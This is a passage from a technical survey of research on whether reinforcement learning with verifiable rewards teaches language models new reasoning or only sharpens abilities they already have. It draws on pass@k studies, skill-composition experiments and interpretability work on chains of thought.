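Chollet's account doesn't strictly imply the second result, because a base model might also put together a new program for a puzzle, if only once in a thousand tries. But he thinks that earlier models couldn't combine their parts, so he should expect training to make at least some combinations possible for the first time. The interface view makes no prediction here, because a next-token predictor can run a program whether it learned it in pretraining or from rewards.

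### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers compare the two models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly. Drawing k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers and calculate:

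pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Using the observed success rate of 1/4 in the first formula gives 44%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

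Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90%, while the rate on the second falls to zero.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | about 99% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each question is asked once, but the base model takes the lead at 35 attempts. With 256 attempts, the trained model can no longer solve half of the problems it could solve before training.

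Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if the model can't identify which one. It therefore measures what a model can produce, and a user benefits only if a verifier can pick out the right answer. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 36% chance that 1,024 attempts all fail.

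### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from models before and after RLVR. Other groups had published most of these models.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
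| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The starting models for mathematics were true base models. Those for the other two subjects had already had some fine-tuning.

The trained model led on all these tests with one attempt (k = 1), but the base model overtook it, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, two trained models known for high AIME scores, also eventually fell behind their base models, despite an early lead of nearly 30 points.

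On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model might have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the answers the base model was most likely to write. But this test covered only two AIME problems.

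To follow the change over time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The remaining 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Sampling a trained model more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of such losses.

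These results are better evidence that coverage fails to grow than that it must shrink. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left pass@256 on the 821 problems at or slightly above the base model's score. Their curves are also less reliable at the largest k, because they drew only that many answers per problem. Each problem there counts as either solved or unsolved, so on AIME 2024 a single lucky answer moves the curve by more than three points.

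A model trained by distillation clearly beat its base model at every k. DeepSeek made this model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on chains of thought that R1 had written. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning from a stronger model, while current RLVR can't.

The comparison shows that R1's chains contained something that Qwen rarely produced by itself. DeepSeek trained R1 from a much larger base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using outcome rewards and edited examples. Either V3-Base could already reason this way or the training taught it to, and we can't determine which by sampling from Qwen.

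### Lucky guesses

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. If one correct try counts as a solution, the program would solve about 19 of 30 problems on average. A base model given many tries could therefore look capable partly because it gives many different answers.

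In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which its developers had trained on 17,000 maths problems. A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded every chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

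By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When only answers reached by sound reasoning counted, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after Qwen's training data ended. It was smaller on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

How well this answers Yue and colleagues depends on how reliably the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model, finds errors. DAPO-Qwen-32B may reason better, or it may write in a way that makes its errors harder for the judge to find, and Wen and colleagues accept that their results also fit the second explanation. Yue and colleagues had also checked for guessing. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that their 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally answer without any working, and the curves still crossed on the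 remaining 18. They then read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest of these. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. A base model can therefore sometimes reason its way to a hard answer, but these problems are too few to show how often large-k scores depend on luck.

Programming gives a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead over the distilled model it started from on most of six editions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1, which started from the same model, also stayed ahead of it on the most recent edition because of its results on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for other coding models. Guessing can't explain that disagreement,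 which probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose a correct chain leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with probability β, and a share p of the chains is correct. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are:

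correct chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed chain: −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose a model produces a correct chain of reasoning with probability p = 0.2, and correct and flawed chains reach the right answer with probabilities α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.44. After subtracting the average and dividing by σ, a correct chain gets +1.46 on average and a flawed one −0.36, so training makes correct chains more common. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives the full proof and points out that training could reinforce flawed reasoning if a model's biases led to right answers.

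The argument holds only if p is above zero. It shows that training favours sound reasoning the model already produces sometimes, which is still a form of reweighting, though a more useful one than favouring lucky answers. Once every answer in a group is right, GRPO provides no further training signal, so flawed chains of reasoning survive. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but for a typical one of these questions, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers.

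### Longer training and the questions it loses

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier studies may have stopped training too soon. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), trains a small distilled model of 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks. It loosens GRPO's clipping and periodically resets the reference model to keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what the model could do on puzzles made of letters on a grid, where the starting model had done badly.

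Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested two versions of it and several other models in *The Invisible Leash?*. Because a model gives every text some probability, they counted a question as accessible to a model only if the model's chance of answering correctly was above a small threshold. They estimated that chance by drawing a fixed number of answers, up to 8,192 for most of the maths questions and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. For each question, they recorded whether the base model and the trained model had each solved it at least once, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

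| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version, 1.5 billion weights | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The second version of ProRL gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. The first version stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts shown. One of the three was arc_1d, which resembles the ARC grids but has only one row.

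Many of ProRL's most striking improvements disappear when the models get enough attempts at each question. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt, against the starting model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, against 40%.

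Chance alone would produce gains about as often as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains. Lucky guesses might explain some of the difference. With 8,192 attempts, a blind guesser would hit an AIME answer more than 99.9% of the time, so AIME scores with that many attempts are weak evidence of reasoning. On the 2024 exam, the starting model scored 93.3% with that many attempts and ProRL scored 83.3%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues also found that training concentrates a model's final answers on fewer values, which leaves fewer chances to be right by accident. They accept that even rare false positives can matter with so many attempts, and they didn't check the reasoning.

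A further comparison suggests that the training method matters. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on the same problems, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. Imitation maintained or raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts on all six maths tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems with a single attempt, compared with 36.0% for imitation, but with 256 attempts it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

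### Programs in an unfamiliar language

Sun and colleagues think broad benchmarks are a poor place to look for new abilities. The starting model can already solve most of the questions, and each hard question comes up too rarely in training for the model to make progress on it. They built DELTA, a set of programming tasks that includes problems the starting model never solves.

Success is hardest to explain by memory on the problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The model must write a program that removes colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these programs and explained it in the prompt. They also wrote new puzzles, and old solutions to the game existed only as images, so the model is unlikely to have seen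 anything similar in training.

In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain series of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then tried several kinds of training.

Rewarding only programs that passed every test did not improve the model, because no program passed and so there were no differences in reward for GRPO to use. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but improvement stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. Training succeeded when a short period with this graded reward was followed by the all-tests reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of programs were fully correct. Performance then rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

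Strictly speaking, this too could be reweighting. If all 128 attempts failed on each of the 100 test puzzles, those 12,800 failures would be unlikely at an average success rate much above one in 4,000, but likely at one in 100,000. Training also samples far more programs than the test did, about 346,000 over 450 steps at 768 per step. But the strict reward failed when Sun and colleagues used it from the start, so correct programs were too rare at that point for training to build on, and for practical purposes the starting model lacked the skill.

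The experiment is less clear about strict outcome rewards, which score a program only as right or wrong. These taught the model nothing until partial credit had brought it close enough to succeed occasionally. Training on easier puzzles could also prepare the model. When Sun and colleagues trained it on basic puzzles and then on a family about matching colour patterns, it went on to master HAS. Using puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers for the second stage didn't help, though they were about as difficult. On a harder family called PREPEND, even partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

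DELTA also tests how far a new skill carries over to other problems. The model learned to write simulations of balls bouncing inside polygons, training separately on features such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined these features in several unseen ways, such as a moving container with gravity, up from near zero. On harder versions of familiar problems, its scores fell steadily, to single digits at the hardest level. It scored near zero when a problem needed a different idea, such as noticing that a ball would repeat the same path forever.

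### Combining familiar skills

The bouncing-ball results suggest that reinforcement learning is most likely to add new combinations of old skills. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this with simple functions on strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then f(g("abc")) is "ccbbaa". According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first trained models on the individual functions and withheld the combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions, and the skill transferred to new settings.

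If a model can carry out f and g separately but almost never applies one after the other correctly, learning to do so gives it a procedure it lacked. This is close to what Chollet means by synthesising a program from stored parts, although the prompt here names the functions and their order, so the model doesn't have to search for the program. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the functions but leaves their definitions out of its prompts, so a model must have learned what each one does. It counts a test as unfamiliar only if its combination of functions appeared in neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning.

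*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It paired mathematical skills and trained models on each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed when one problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a model can join two pieces of a simulation, while a maths problem may need a new step that belongs to neither skill.

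The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model practised beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small calculations, each feeding its result into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five when the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. If the data covered only single calculations, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that, in its own setting, the model needs to have seen some combinations first.

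Several studies support including combined problems in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills involved, but training on those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three.

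| Weights | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on chains longer than those they were trained on. They don't measure whether the base models could have solved such chains in a thousand attempts.

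A model that solves longer problems may also be merely continuing for longer, rather than combining skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the two using Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The paper represents each solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c + d) splits evenly into two smaller tasks, while a − (b × (c + d)) puts most of the work on the right. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had not practised. They learned evenly split trees first and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right. The models had therefore learned to reuse smaller solutions, though not equally well in every arrangement.

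### When training sharpens and when it adds

Experiments that control both the earlier training and the reinforcement learning offer one way to reconcile these findings. In multiplication experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, outcome rewards worked only when the earlier training had already taught the model the procedure. *Select and Improve* found a similar result for chains of calculations, although it controlled only the fine-tuning.

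The same training method can therefore seem to teach new solutions, do nothing, or only make existing solutions more reliable, depending on the problem. If the base model already solves a problem in 10% of attempts, rewards will make it reliable, but pass@256 can hardly rise because it is already almost 100%. If successes are so rare that training never meets one, strict outcome rewards provide no signal to learn from. Gains in coverage are most likely between these extremes, when the model has the component skills and sometimes gets partway, and easier problems or partial credit can take it further. Maths benchmarks contain many problems of the first kind, and Sun and colleagues looked for the other kinds.

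A model could cross that gap by repeatedly proposing, checking and revising steps, as Setlur and Kumar describe. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. A model that never checks its work solves the problem in 0.2^5, or 0.03%, of attempts, and its pass@256 is about 8%. A model that checks each step perfectly and has up to ten tries at it gets the step right 89% of the time and solves the problem in 57% of single attempts. With 20 steps, the first model would practically never succeed, and the second would succeed about one time in ten.

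Both models are equally good at each step, but the second samples repeatedly within its chain of thought, where it can keep the steps that worked instead of starting again. On short problems, a base model can make up for this with more attempts, which would produce the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found, but it can't on long ones. Real models check their work imperfectly, and some base models already check theirs, so actual differences would be smaller. Still, the example suggests that researchers looking for new abilities should look at long problems whose steps a model can check.

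Setlur and Kumar add that the resulting procedure should keep working when the model gets more room to write than it had in training. Yue and colleagues' GRPO run met all of Setlur and Kumar's conditions for mere sharpening, with answers of at most 8,192 tokens, a narrow set of problems and a right-or-wrong reward. It also lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. ProRL trained for longer and on broader tasks but still lost more solvable questions than it gained, so those changes aren't enough by themselves.

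None of these comparisons used a model close in size to the largest commercial ones. Wen and colleagues note that cost limits most studies to models of at most 32 billion weights. Neither they nor Yue and colleagues compared a base model with its trained version above that size, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is about 20 times as large. The 2026 experiments on combining skills that report a model size also stayed within that limit, and the largest model in *Composition-RL* had 30 billion weights. In the tests by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, the 14-billion model lost far fewer questions than the 1.5-billion ones, but it also gained fewer, partly because its starting model had left fewer unsolved. A frontier base model would leave even fewer unsolved, so a useful test would need problems hard enough for it to fail hundreds of times.

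## Whether the written reasoning and the model's internals work like a program

Pass@k counts right answers but doesn't show how a model reached them. If a chain of thought is a program that the model runs, its steps should produce the answer, and changing a step should change the answer in a way we can calculate beforehand.

Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. A researcher changes the 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If the model is running the written reasoning as a program, it should add 340 and 78 and answer 418. If it answers 408, it may have worked out the product inside its layers without using the written steps. But it may also have corrected the mistake, as a program with a built-in check would, so researchers have to read what the model wrote next. If it answers something else, such as 395, the text affects the model but doesn't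 work as a step in the calculation.

### Changing one number in a multiplication

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran almost exactly this test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on two tasks with all the working shown. One was digit-by-digit long multiplication. The other was finding the largest total on any path through a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The working for this second task is another grid that holds the running totals. If a cell holds 61 and the totals above and to the left of it are 20 and 56, its total is 56 + 61 = 117.

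The model almost always multiplied correctly when it was trained to write the steps, but when it was trained to give only the answer, it had trouble with three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones.

Zhu and colleagues then took chains that the model had written for four-digit multiplications, changed one number in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in a step that multiplied 8493 by 7. The model then wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is what long multiplication gives with the changed carry. They counted a case as a success if the final answer matched what a program would compute from the changed number.

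| Result of changing one number | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer changed as predicted | 7,383 | 73.8% |
| Model took a shortcut around the changed number | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Model added the partial products wrongly | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial product didn't match its own digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Other errors | 62 | 0.6% |

The successes include easy cases, because some of the changes were to the last line of the working, which the model only had to copy. But the model may also have used the changed number in the wrong additions and just added incorrectly. The success rate was even higher on the grid task.

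The shortcuts mostly occurred when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. In one example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the original product for that step. It had apparently copied 7967 from the question instead of assembling the digits it had just written. So even within one chain, the model used some of the written numbers but not others.

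Accuracy stayed about the same when Zhu and colleagues removed words around the numbers, such as "digit" and "carry", from the training examples. In multiplication, it also changed little when they replaced each digit-by-digit step with a special token that stored the result as a vector, except on one size of grid, where it fell by 9%. The model needed the intermediate values, but they didn't have to be in a form that people could read.

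The model could also do only a limited amount of work between tokens. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring totals in the grid task, the model had to compare and add as many as three times before each token. It still handled totals of one or two digits but got almost none of the larger ones right. We would expect this if each token allows only a fixed amount of serial work.

These results show that written steps can hold the state of a calculation. They are weaker evidence of how a reasoning model behaves on a new problem, because Zhu and colleagues trained this model on many thousands of examples of one fixed procedure.

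### Solving a maze with another maze's working

Kambhampati's group found that written working can help a model even when that working has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The training examples included working from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell by adding the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the cell with the lowest score next. A cell that is five steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, scores 5 + 7 = 12.

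The working lists each cell when A* first considers it and again when A* finishes with it. A separate program can replay this list and find the first illegal step, which nobody can do reliably for a chain of thought in ordinary language.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on mazes, each with its correct path and the working from its own search. They trained others on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the working, so each maze came with the search for a different maze. The table gives the share of 1,000 new mazes for which each model found a legal path. The tree-shaped mazes have no loops, and the caves are open spaces generated by a random walk.

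| Training mazes | Working in training | Tree-shaped mazes | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-shaped | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Tree-shaped | Same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tree-shaped | Different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Same maze | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Different maze | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled working never wrote a valid search for the maze they were solving. Yet compared with the models trained on correct working, they did slightly better on tree-shaped mazes and much better on caves. The advantage persisted when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-walls comparison with different starting weights.

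Next, they trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The model trained on random-wall mazes with the right working improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on that kind of maze, but the share of its correct paths that came with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The matching model for tree-shaped mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and nearly all its correct paths still came with valid working. So outcome rewards may preserve or erode the meaning of the steps, since they don't depend on the steps.

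The shuffled working can't have served as a record of the search, because it described another maze. It may have helped by giving the network more tokens, and so more computation for finding the path in its activations while it wrote irrelevant text. Or it may have helped only during training, by providing thousands of extra examples of how coordinates, neighbouring cells and distances relate. Researchers could test this by making the trained model skip its working. If it still found the path, the text had mattered only in training. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model would never have practised answering directly.

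The results also don't show that a model ignores its working when the working is correct. To test that, Valmeekam and colleagues would have to change a step in the working, as Zhu and colleagues did. But there are signs that the working doesn't always determine the path. In about 8% of answers from the model trained on tree-shaped mazes with correct working, every search step was legal but the path didn't match the search.

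Valmeekam and colleagues got a different result with a larger, pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 tree-shaped mazes with the A* working written out in English. On test mazes generated by another method, which produces long corridors, the model scored 78.2% after training without working, 99.3% with the right working and 76.6% with shuffled working. Across the five test sets, the right working did best on four, and shuffled working did worse than no working on four.

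Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because shuffled working raised the score far above the original model's 1.3%. But training on paths alone did too, so the irrelevant working seems to have added nothing. The team suspects that Qwen had already seen mazes in training and mainly needed to learn the answer format. If so, the benefit of shuffled working may be limited to models that haven't already been trained on the task.

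### Which sentences change the answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought has no fixed format, so researchers can't easily calculate what should follow from a changed sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each sentence affects the final answer. They studied DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as released, on ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

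For every sentence, the model continued the chain 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. Bogdan and colleagues kept only the second kind of continuation if it began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the two sets of final answers:

importance = D_KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it )

Suppose half the continuations without a sentence end in 19 and half in 20, while 90% of those with it end in 19 and 10% in 20. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

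Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step had the most influence by this measure. Sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact had less, although calculations were the most common kind, at 33% of all sentences. In a second test, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect in that test.

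This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that changing a calculated number usually changed the answer. They forced a wrong number on the model, whereas Bogdan and colleagues had it write the sentence again. Once the reasoning calls for adding 340 and 68, the model will probably get 408 however it words the sentence, so rewriting the calculation changes little. Choosing a different method can lead to a different answer. We would expect the same of a program, in which the instructions determine which calculations happen and each calculation has only one right result.

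In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, giving 20, and its chance of a correct answer fell over the next several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of a correct answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 binary digits, flagged the conflict with 20 and checked its arithmetic. It then identified its mistake, which was counting the leading zero.

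Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on every later sentence. In this chain, this linked the decision to recheck to two later sentences, one noting the conflict between 19 and 20 and one explaining the mistake. The effects of blocking agreed with those of rewriting in 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some of the effects may also be artificial, because the model was not trained with attention blocked in this way.

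This chain comes closer to the search that Chollet describes than the other evidence from edited text does. The model tried one procedure, tested it against a second and rejected the first, and the decision to switch affected the answer. But this is a single example, and Bogdan and colleagues selected problems on which the model's answer wasn't settled in advance.

On easier problems the model may have the answer before it writes any working. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports that language models depend far more on a final answer in the prompt than on the reasoning that leads to it, and suggests that much of their reasoning may be rationalisation. But a model that relies on an answer in the prompt may still have to work one out when none is given, so the experiment is weak evidence about chains that start from the question alone.

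### A rule held in activations

If a model can solve a problem without writing useful steps, the procedure may be inside its layers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama3-70B, a released model that isn't a reasoning model. The task was to infer a rule from two examples and apply it to a third. For instance:

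```
cat   box   cat
lamp  tree  lamp
door  fish  ?
```

The rule is that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "door". In the other version of the task, the third word repeats the second. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which ones usually occur together. The model answered correctly 95% of the time without writing out any steps.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each using different attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text). Heads in the early layers replace each word with a label for its role, such as "first" or "second". Heads in the middle layers use the two examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up the word that has this role in the third line. In programming terms, the roles are variables, and the last stage looks up a variable's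 value.

To test this, they copied activations from one prompt into another. The second prompt might be:

```
box   cat   cat
tree  lamp  lamp
fish  door  ?
```

The answer is again "door", but now because the third word repeats the second. Suppose we copy the output of some heads from this prompt into the first one. If the heads carry the word "door", the answer won't change. If they carry the role "second", the model should answer "fish", which is second in the first prompt. Copying from certain heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "fish", as the proposal predicts. Another pair of prompts, with the same rule but the words swapped, showed which later heads look up the word.

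Yang and colleagues then disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effect. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three types. When they disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

The labels kept some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as an approximate version of symbol processing. Their task had only two possible rules, and both amount to copying an earlier word. The experiment therefore shows a model choosing the right simple procedure and running it, which is much less than assembling a new procedure for an ARC puzzle. Still, it is direct evidence that a model can infer and apply a rule without writing it down.

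Models may need long training to develop such mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task. The networks given a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple token statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. A model's early success on a task may therefore come from a different process than its later success.

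### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a procedure inside models and found something much less orderly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* studied four models that predate reasoning models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The models answered short sums such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token.

They used the same kind of copying to find which parts of the network mattered. In Llama3-8B, these parts alone reproduced 96% of the full model's performance. The right answer became readable in the activations only halfway through the network. After that point, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) did most of the computation.

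Each of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to patterns such as one of the inputs lying in a certain range. Neurons like these can produce an answer together without any one of them identifying it alone. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results below 165. Together they would favour 158, the correct answer.

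Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern, and they conclude that the combination explains most of the model's accuracy. The order of the heuristics doesn't matter, because each adds its contribution to the total. This differs from the method taught in schools, where the units have to come before the tens.

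The bag of heuristics isn't memorisation either, since there are about half a million additions of whole numbers with results up to 1,000 and only 3,200 neurons. It counts as a kind of program if a program only has to be shorter than a list of its answers. But a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is no use for eight-digit numbers, so we wouldn't expect the method to extend to longer sums the way the school method does.

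Models may use more than heuristics for longer sums. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another 2024 study, which found that models form discrete internal states while solving multi-digit arithmetic problems. Yang and colleagues' results also limit what we can conclude from the heuristics. They and the heuristics study both examined Llama3-70B, so the same network can process roles much like variables in one task and combine many narrow rules in another.

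A chain of thought can also combine heuristic steps into a systematic procedure. To multiply 17 by 24, a model may write out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, get each product from a bag of heuristics, and carry the results forward in the text. The method for combining them would still be long multiplication, just as a program is still a program if the chip running it looks up small products in a table.

### Steering a base model to reason

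None of these studies of activations compared a reasoning model with its base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such pairs, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trained base models by reinforcement learning alone. Four more were DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on R1's reasoning chains. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

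First, Venhoff and colleagues sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's activations while it wrote them. The kinds were meant to capture operations such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. Then, for each kind, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence when they added it to the model's activations.

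Finally, they combined the two models. Both read the text so far and predict the next token. If they agree, the system writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add, and the base model, steered by that vector, chooses the token. This table gives some of the scores on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
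|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
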